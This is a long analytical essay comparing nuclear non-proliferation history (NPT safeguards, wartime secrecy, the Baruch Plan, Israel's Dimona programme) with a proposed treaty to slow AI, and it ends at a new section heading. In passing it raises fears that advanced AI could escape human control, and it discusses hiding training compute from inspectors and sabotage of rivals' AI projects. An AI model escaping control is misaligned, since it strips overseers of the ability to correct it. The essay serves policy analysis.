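# Secret nuclear programmes and what they suggest about a treaty to slow AI

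## What does the comparison claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

A treaty to slow AI would be an international agreement to limit or temporarily halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. No such treaty is in force. Supporters fear that systems far more capable than humans would escape human control or give enormous power to whoever built them first. They think a treaty is needed because no country will hold back alone while its rivals continue. Sceptics think a treaty would fail because at least one country would cheat.

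Both camps argue from nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, commits nearly every country not to build them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check. The AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects this model, but reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as a guide for governing AI and that Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI have argued for an agency on the same scale.

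### Two readings of the same record

The pessimistic reading, at its strongest, is that someone always defects in secret. Israel and South Africa hid their bombs. Iraq, Libya and Syria joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and pursued weapons anyway, in facilities that inspectors missed. On this reading, if governments took those risks for a weapon that earns no money, they will take larger ones for AI, which could make its owner rich as well as strong. Cheating may also be easier to hide. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause is meaningless if nobody can detect defection, and that a country can hardly test a bomb unnoticed today, whereas training a large AI model may look like ordinary cloud computing. This contrast somewhat overstates how easy it is to catch a secret nuclear programme. A test explosion comes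 at the end of a weapons programme, when it is late to intervene, and neither Israel nor South Africa ever announced one.

Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, makes the optimistic case in the magazine Asterisk that nuclear restraint held far better than almost anyone forecast. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 countries with the bomb, but today there are nine. Robichaud thinks this is mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and chose not to build one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that no state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a fact on which treaty supporters rely heavily.

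Both readings can be right, since one is about attempts and the other is about bombs. The real disagreement is about how many failures a treaty can have and still be a success. Nine nuclear states looks like success if the alternative was twenty-five, and somebody who wants an AI treaty to give safety researchers ten more years could also judge it against having no treaty. Others set a much stricter standard. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the companion website to a book arguing that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, would kill everyone. The draft credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but it describes a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as no less dangerous than a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, an AI treaty with the NPT's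 success rate would be a disaster, because one defector is enough to cause catastrophe.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, and that even North Korea, which flouted international law to get the bomb, has never used it on an enemy. The example supports the argument only in part, because North Korea did build the bomb, and If Anyone Builds It treats building superintelligence as the fatal step. The argument therefore works only if leaders come to share the book's view of the danger.

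### Why a bomb needs a factory

No nuclear weapon can explode without fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. As Baker explains, getting this material is the hardest step, and designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Inspectors therefore spend their time counting uranium and plutonium.

The uranium route to a bomb requires enrichment. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. Less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, a plant has to separate them by weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands of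 them together, each passing its richer gas to the next. Reactor fuel needs only mild enrichment, but an operator can rearrange the same centrifuges to make weapon material.

The other route is reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The plutonium forms when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to cut it up, dissolve it and extract the plutonium by remote control behind heavy shielding. A state that takes this route needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

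A nuclear weapon needs little nuclear material, but producing that material takes a lot of work. The IAEA estimates that one weapon takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Critics put the true figures at between an eighth and a half of those amounts. Even if all the uranium-235 could be extracted, getting 25 kilograms would take about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. A secret programme therefore has to hide buildings, specialised equipment and many people, though a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor.

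Much of the equipment used to make nuclear weapons also serves civilian nuclear power, so a country can have nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly, without having decided to build one. Robichaud estimates that two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge. Latency makes it harder to say which countries have the bomb. It also makes it harder to say when a country has defected, because a government can spend years moving closer to a weapon by entirely legal steps.

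### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

The NPT divides its members into two groups. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anybody and not to help countries without the bomb to make one. They also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they do not promise to give up their own weapons, and the text sets no deadline. Every other member promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them.

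Article IV of the treaty protects an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and no article bans enrichment or reprocessing. The treaty does not define "manufacture" or set penalties for breaking its rules. If the IAEA finds a serious breach, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide whether to act. A member can also leave under Article X by giving three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. The country itself decides whether such events have occurred.

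Article III obliges members without the bomb to accept safeguards, which are IAEA checks on all nuclear material in peaceful use within their territory. Under the standard arrangement, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each. Inspectors then check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, taking samples, examining seals and reviewing footage from their own cameras. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion.

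The inspections worked as an audit. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. It is harder to say whether the inspections deterred anyone, because cheats could more easily build another plant and not declare it. Before the 1990s, inspectors had very little power to look for undeclared plants, and the IAEA did not use satellite images. Iraq ran its secret programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and the IAEA learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the Gulf War of 1991.

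Baker gathers several explanations from specialists for why negotiators left such a gap, but warns that the specialists offer little evidence for them. In these explanations, negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They thought most countries could not build a complete fuel industry on their own, and they knew that few governments would let inspectors roam. The IAEA also lacked good methods for finding hidden sites.

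After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension of safeguards. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear-related activity and, with some qualifications, give inspectors access to almost any location. Inspectors can swab surfaces there for uranium particles. Robichaud says 140 states have accepted the protocol, which leaves dozens of NPT members under the older rules.

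Safeguards differ from arms-control verification, in which rivals check each other's compliance with limits that both have accepted, such as a ceiling on missiles. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that writers on AI treat the two as interchangeable. The distinction matters because the NPT asked five powers to keep their weapons from others, whereas a treaty to slow AI would have to restrain the leading powers too. It would probably need both IAEA-style inspectors and rivals willing to open their facilities to each other. Panda also judges that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and the history of the safeguards gap fits that judgement fairly well.

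### Four legal positions

People who say that states "cheated" on nuclear weapons often lump together governments in quite different legal positions.

The countries that built nuclear bombs in the 1940s and 1950s broke no non-proliferation treaty, because none existed yet. The same is true of Israel, which, by Robichaud's account, secretly built its first bomb in 1967, a year before the NPT opened for signature.

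Other governments built nuclear weapons in secret while outside the NPT. Their secrecy may have broken other undertakings, such as assurances to a foreign supplier, but it did not break the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. None of them could join as a nuclear-weapon state, because none had exploded a device by the 1967 cut-off, so joining would mean giving up their weapons. South Africa made six warheads, dismantled them in 1989 and joined only afterwards.

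Strictly speaking, only members that breach the treaty are cheats. Baker, relying on a chronology by the political scientist Philipp Bleek, lists seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The list omits Taiwan. Its government ratified the treaty and accepted inspections, so its later weapons work belongs with the breaches. But most countries have since stopped recognising Taiwan as a state, and its formal standing under the treaty is unsettled.

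Only North Korea has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was already in breach when it announced its withdrawal, since IAEA inspectors had found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Baker calls the way it withdrew procedurally questionable. It acquired nuclear weapons several years later.

A bomb built outside the treaty is therefore poor evidence that inspections fail, because inspectors had no general right to search there. It is better evidence that a treaty will not stop every programme if some countries don't join. Iraq's hidden plants are the relevant evidence of weak verification. North Korea raises a different worry, about what other countries will do once they know about a secret programme.

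### What a treaty to slow AI would restrict

Developers build modern AI systems through training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs well. Training requires processing power, called compute, which specialised chips supply. Treaty proposals concentrate on compute because chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, so their role in AI is roughly that of fissile material in nuclear weapons.

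The draft from If Anyone Builds It has specific numbers, which its drafters describe as guesses. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Leading companies have already passed that scale, so the ban would halt training at the frontier. Developers would have to report runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse them. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

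Sixteen H100s have a combined rated speed of about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. A developer who hid a cluster of that size would have to run it at full rated speed for two years without interruption to reach the banned threshold. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed. A larger hidden cluster would reach the threshold proportionately sooner.

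The draft also covers research, because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The NPT, by contrast, encourages members to exchange scientific information for peaceful uses. Not every proposal is a ban. As an illustration, Baker describes a milder rule, without endorsing it, that would stop the training of a large model if its measured ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level.

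The parallel with uranium is weakest for model weights. A state needs more fissile material for each bomb it builds, whereas a developer or a thief can copy a trained model's weights like any other file. Running the copy still takes chips, but usually far fewer than training did, so controls on compute are most effective before training finishes.

### What an analogy can do

Hatz (2025) disagrees with critics who would drop the nuclear comparison altogether because of differences that large. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and finds several uses of the comparison that do not require the two technologies to be alike.

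One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Another use is to warn of what fails, and even a difference between the technologies can be instructive. If a method of inspection worked only because uranium is radioactive, designers of an AI treaty know they need something else. The history also widens the range of options people will discuss. Governments after 1945 seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which makes similar ideas for AI sound less outlandish. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a treaty, treats the NPT and the bans on chemical and biological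 weapons as signs that comparable things have happened before, but warns against taking them as proof that an AI treaty would be routine.

Hatz's case is persuasive, but her method limits what it can establish. She included only works that draw recommendations about AI from nuclear history, so nearly all the writers had already decided that the comparison was worth making. Her review shows how they use it but doesn't establish whether their lessons are correct. She also repeats a caution from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of the bomb, that there is only one such history and the record of it may be biased.

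The record of secret nuclear programmes is biased because it leaves out any that stayed secret. Baker doubts that there are many of these. Governments that want the bomb for deterrence or prestige have a reason to let others know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid.

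## Why was the first race to the bomb not stopped?

No non-proliferation treaty existed during the race for the first atomic bomb, but the race is still a useful test of restraint because people tried to hold the technology back. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep the key discoveries out of print, and in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over putting atomic energy under the United Nations. Both attempts failed. The United States also kept building its bomb after Germany, the rival it had feared, surrendered in 1945.

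### The attempt to keep fission quiet

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom release two or more, those neutrons could strike further atoms, and the energy released would multiply rapidly. Nobody yet knew of an atom that behaved like this. Uranium became a candidate in December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron. He published the discovery almost immediately.

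Szilard, by then in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing results that could help Nazi Germany make a bomb. But Spencer Weart wrote in Physics Today (1976) that even scientists who felt responsible for the consequences of their discoveries traditionally found secrecy abhorrent. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem, doubted the danger was real. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard explains that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

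In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy told Katja Grace that Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish scientists not to publish on chain reactions. Fermi reluctantly kept quiet, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. This was one too high, but the true number was still enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed. Grace also wrote a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), her study concluded that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes.

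If the physicists in Paris had not published their results, others would probably not have been delayed for long. Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction might be possible within about a week of the news of fission getting out.

Szilard had more success with later results. He persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on what turned out to be the plutonium route to a bomb. The editors of *Physical Review* withheld bomb-related papers throughout the war and published them in 1946 (APS News, 2024). Wellerstein told Grace that this was Szilard's most important contribution. Individual self-censorship grew into screening by journals, then civilian government secrecy, and by 1943 military secrecy.

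It is hard to say whether any of this slowed Germany. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Fermi found that pure graphite worked and, at Szilard's urging, did not publish. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and turned to heavy water, which left them dependent on a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Publishing Fermi's result might not have corrected their mistake, since Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans apparently never noticed. German physicists also worked out the plutonium route independently, within two months of Turner's letter to Szilard. According to MIRI, Grace concluded that secrecy probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, since Germany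 fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard's campaign is weak evidence that scientists could slow AI by voluntarily agreeing not to publish. He had to persuade scientists in only a few countries, yet one refusal was enough to make the main result public. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that AI research is more public and more international than nuclear research was, and that private companies do most of the development.

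### Racing an absent rival

Fear of a German bomb persuaded many scientists to work on an Allied one. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. The figure was far too low, but it made a bomb look practical. The two men told the British government that no shelter would protect against such a weapon and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. Frisch later said he had continued because some German scientists had very probably had the same idea.

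The American effort began slowly. Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939, which Szilard helped to arrange, warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons, but the resulting committee paid only for modest experiments. Wellerstein, in his interview with Grace, dates the real change to 1941, when British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The chairman of the American committee filed the British report away until a visiting physicist, Mark Oliphant, asked what had happened to it. The United States committed fully in late 1942. By Ord's figures, it spent over a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three, and the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people in June 1944.

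Germany never came close to building a bomb. In April 1942 its physicists showed that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg recognised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a much larger programme. The physicists did not ask, an accident damaged their prototype, and the government gave the work lower priority. For most of the war the physicists arranged their uranium in layers, which works less well than a lattice of separate lumps. They first tried a lattice in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

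Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so a lack of money doesn't explain why Germany failed to build one. Ord puts more weight on the loss of scientists. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 emigrated, and some of them later helped the Allies.

The Allies could have learned some of this earlier. Ord finds it puzzling that they did so little spying on a programme they feared enough to sabotage. Apart from an earlier search in Italy, American agents went looking for the German project only after the D-Day landings of June 1944, the month employment on the Manhattan Project peaked. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so when the Americans tested their first bomb that July, they knew without any secret intelligence that their original rival had gone.

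The work continued because the bomb had acquired other uses. American leaders wanted to end the war with Japan without an invasion, and some also wanted to impress the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The scientists had little say. Following a decision by Roosevelt, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told them in 1941 not to discuss policy. Some had also stopped thinking about why they had joined, including one participant described in CERN Courier. But in Chicago, where the pace was slower, scientists began discussing postwar control of the bomb. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan clear terms and a chance to surrender. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman.

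Ord thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew, although signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. That seems right for 1940 or 1941, when a German bomb was possible and no agreement with Hitler could have removed the danger. The argument is much weaker for 1944, because by then the Allies had spent years and a great deal of money without seriously trying to find out whether Germany was close to a bomb. Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing." Better intelligence in 1942 might have changed minds like his. It is less likely to have stopped the project, because the government carried on in 1945 even though it knew Germany had lost.

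### How long the secret lasted

The Manhattan Project hid its main laboratory in the New Mexico desert, but the Soviet Union still had spies inside it. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the British report that the bomb was feasible, so Moscow learned of its findings at about the same time as the American scientists. In 1943 spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium for a bomb. This was valuable because Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which need enriched uranium. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, had supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total material from spies at 10,000 typed pages.

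Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to Ord. Richard Rhodes, on whose histories Ord relies heavily, favours two years, mainly because Soviet scientists would otherwise have learned about plutonium only in August 1945. Secrecy itself also led Soviet physicists to guess that an American project existed, because the names of leading scientists had vanished from the journals.

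The American government itself then published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was made, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, wanted a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they could not. Ord thinks the report was of little use to Soviet scientists, who already knew much of it, while Zaidi and Dafoe call it especially helpful and note that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Both studies mention the same blunder. The first edition contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Groves had the sentence removed from the second edition, and Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions.

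American officials nevertheless expected their monopoly to last. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Most military planners expected it to take longer, and Pincher, a war plan drawn up after 1945, assumed that the monopoly would probably hold until 1956. Groves wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry was nowhere near capable of repeating the Manhattan Project. He also believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. The United States and Britain had tried to keep it scarce by buying up the world's supply, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. But Soviet engineers used uranium captured in Germany, which brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Many American policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.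 The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised nearly all of them.

Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. The government did not attack, partly because the public was tired of fighting and partly because an attack would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet army overran much of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence also played a part, and that credible news of Soviet progress might have pushed the United States towards war. Early warning usually helps anybody trying to enforce restraint, but here it might have led to a war worse than a Soviet bomb.

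Ord argues from the spying at Los Alamos that, even with security as tight as it was there, key ideas in AI would reach rivals within about two months to two years, so a leading developer cannot count on a long lead in which to work on safety. The evidence supports his claim about leaks better than his conclusion about the lead. Ideas did leak, though to a spy service with unusual advantages. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and many of its agents believed in communism and were insulted by offers of money. But the Soviet test came nearly four years after Fuchs delivered the detailed design in October 1945, because a state that has the drawings still needs uranium, reactors and a reprocessing plant. Similarly, someone who steals only an AI developer's ideas must still find the compute to train a model. Stolen model weights would be a greater loss, closer to the theft of a finished bomb,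 because the model would already be trained.

The LessWrong essay *reflections on making the atomic bomb* supposes that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once. It concludes that a pause in AI would make little long-term difference and might leave rivals level with each other. This is possible, but the essay treats the other programmes as independent of the American one. Soviet scientists learned about plutonium from American and British work, and Stalin's government expanded its programme after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible. Without an American project they would have had neither the designs nor the proof, so the delay might have been considerably longer than the essay assumes.

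### Plans for international control

Soon after the war, the American government seriously considered giving up its monopoly on the bomb. Vannevar Bush told Truman in September 1945 that the alternative was a secret arms race. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In March 1946, a group of advisers that included Oppenheimer finished a detailed proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

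The advisers believed that inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own all fissile material and carry out every activity with military uses. It would run the mines, refineries and production plants, and countries would keep only safer work such as civilian power stations, under licence and inspection. Cheating would have been easier to recognise than under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because any national enrichment plant would have been illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Part of the scheme depended on the advisers' mistaken belief that it was technically possible to supply reactors with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a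 bomb.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and made important changes. Williams (2005) quotes the opening of his speech of 14 June 1946, in which he offered a choice "between the quick and the dead." Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival plan. The main differences, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe them, were these:

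| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The UN authority owns all mines and fissile material and runs all dangerous plants | The authority runs only dangerous activities; private firms mine and refine | No international ownership |
| Inspection | The authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | Similar, but a survey of Soviet resources comes first | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
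| Sanctions | No automatic punishment; a balance of plants between countries offers some protection | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack, with no Security Council veto | National law sets penalties, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | The United States hands them over in the last stage | The United States keeps them through the early stages | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |

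Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original report as depending on openness and Soviet-American cooperation. Baruch wanted punishment to be certain instead, and he spent much of the negotiation attacking the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Critics in Washington, including Dean Acheson, thought this was a waste of effort, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council decided. If they were unwilling to do that, abolishing the veto would achieve nothing.

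The order of the steps in each plan mattered more. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and the state of its research at the start, while the United States continued to make bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that these were the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages. The United States could learn about both and then abandon the plan. Gromyko's plan favoured the Soviet Union just as heavily, because it required the Americans to disarm before anyone had tested the system of control. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

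### Would a better offer have worked?

The view that the United States threw away its chance to stop the race has some merit. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to take a more generous approach by telling Stalin about the bomb before using it and beginning talks on control. Churchill dismissed the idea. Ord says Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe believe the president mainly came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk. Ord argues that, with hindsight, there was little to lose because Soviet spies already had access to the technology. A fairer version of the 1946 plan might have had each side reveal and surrender something at every stage.

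The evidence that Stalin would have refused is stronger. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Historians think his government proposed the Gromyko Plan without expecting anybody to accept it. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was an interested party speaking from memory, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Still, there is no comparably strong evidence that Stalin would have agreed. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content with a junior position. A better offer would probably have failed, but it was probably worth making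 because it had little downside and might have revealed more about Soviet intentions.

Some of the difficulty would have remained even under friendlier leaders. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union, as the Soviet government feared. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this conflict between openness and security as a lesson for AI, and it is probably the most useful one in their study. Inspectors who look closely enough at a data centre to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model may also learn the owner's methods and the site's weak points. The conflict was unusually severe in 1946 because only the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was a closed dictatorship. It would be eased by a smaller gap between the leading countries and by methods that confirm compliance without exposing much else.

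Zaidi and Dafoe are also right that fear can make radical proposals respectable. But Hiroshima had shown everybody the danger, and they warn that governments may have to decide about AI without such a demonstration. Even after Hiroshima, support for international control faded within about a year.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog essay that also draws lessons for AI, concludes that partial measures may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The later history fits this. The United Nations disbanded its atomic commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. By the time the treaty was signed in 1968, five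 countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Israel secretly had one.

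## How did Israel build the bomb outside the treaty?

Israel assembled its first nuclear devices around the war of June 1967, before there was a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to break. But it deceived the United States, which opposed the programme. The United States had known about the reactor since 1960 and sent scientists to look at it almost every year.

Much of the evidence comes from American documents published by Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's nuclear programme, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Many American files are still classified, and so are the records of some of the Israeli government's most important discussions.

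### A reactor from France

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, began the project in 1955 by asking whether the country could build an industry able to make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old head of the defence ministry's staff. As Cohen and Burr explain in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015), Peres thought Israel could not develop the technology alone and needed a foreign supplier that would sell it almost everything.

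Israel first asked the United States, requesting a 10-megawatt reactor and ten tons of heavy water in 1956. Heavy water was the moderator German physicists had relied on during the war. American officials replied that a reactor able to make plutonium would need strict safeguards, and Israel dropped the request. It accepted a much smaller American reactor at Soreq, which was useful as cover for the larger one it wanted.

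France was more willing to help. In 1956 it joined Britain and Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union responded with nuclear threats against all three. The experience strengthened France's decision to build its own bomb and persuaded it to help Israel do the same. In October 1957 the two countries signed a secret agreement for a large reactor modelled on one that made plutonium at Marcoule in France.

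The reactor was useless for weapons without a reprocessing plant, and very few people on either side knew that Israel was getting one. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied the plant under a separate contract. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the company continued its work after President Charles de Gaulle officially ended his government's involvement in 1960.

Construction began in 1958 near Dimona, in the Negev desert. In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water. It came directly from Britain, which had bought it for its own weapons programme and no longer needed it. Norway's foreign ministry insisted on a promise of peaceful use and a right to inspect, and Israel accepted both. It seems very likely that Israel broke that promise by using the heavy water to make plutonium for bombs. France agreed to supply uranium, and Israel also bought uranium concentrate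 from Argentina.

The reactor was running by January 1964. Israel finished its six-storey reprocessing plant, built entirely underground, in about 1965 and began making weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (2025), Cohen and Burr write that Israel assembled two or three devices during the crisis that led to the 1967 war. It had a plan to explode one as a demonstration if the country's existence was in danger. Outsiders learned of this only in 2017, when a leading participant's testimony was published after his death.

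### How Washington found out

American officials had several early clues but followed up on none of them. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission, Ernst Bergmann, told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental reactor". Analysts assumed he meant the small reactor at Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told an American official about the heavy water, but a memo about the conversation did not reach senior officials or the CIA until December 1960.

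The government may also have had photographs. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, recalled that U-2 spy planes photographed the digging in 1958 and that analysts judged it a probable nuclear site. He said his director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react, and that he and the director both thought Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb. Cohen and Burr find versions of this story persuasive, but want government records to support it. The official inquiry into the delay blamed lost reports and poor sharing of information. It does not mention the flights, although it may have left out the most secret sources. If Brugioni was right, Eisenhower knew about the site two years before his officials said they had discovered it.

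The acknowledged discovery began in July 1960, when an employee of the American company building the Soreq reactor told the embassy in Tel Aviv that French workers were building a much larger one. Washington asked for more information, but only as a routine priority. That September, the American ambassador noticed the site from a helicopter and asked what it was. His host, an Israeli treasury official, said it was a textile plant. Decades later he told Cohen and Burr that he had made this up on the spot, but in December 1960 he had told diplomats that it "was our story at the time". Other Israelis described the site as a weather station or a metals research centre.

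A French official denied that France was helping to build a power reactor. The denial was true only because the reactor was not designed to generate electricity. Better information came from Henry Gomberg, an American professor of nuclear engineering who visited Israel that autumn as a guest of its atomic energy commission. He heard that one laboratory expected to work with grams of plutonium and concluded that Israel was building a large secret reactor.

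On 8 December 1960 American intelligence agencies agreed that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of Dimona. They expected Israel to have some of this plutonium by 1963 or 1964, which turned out to be too early. After newspapers reported the story, Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was exclusively for peaceful purposes.

The official inquiry concluded that the US government could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year sooner. Even so, it found the reactor more than six years before Israel assembled a device. Eisenhower's officials were furious in private but did little with the time they had left. They asked Israel to explain itself, admit American scientists and accept IAEA safeguards. Ben-Gurion refused the safeguards.

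### Kennedy's demand

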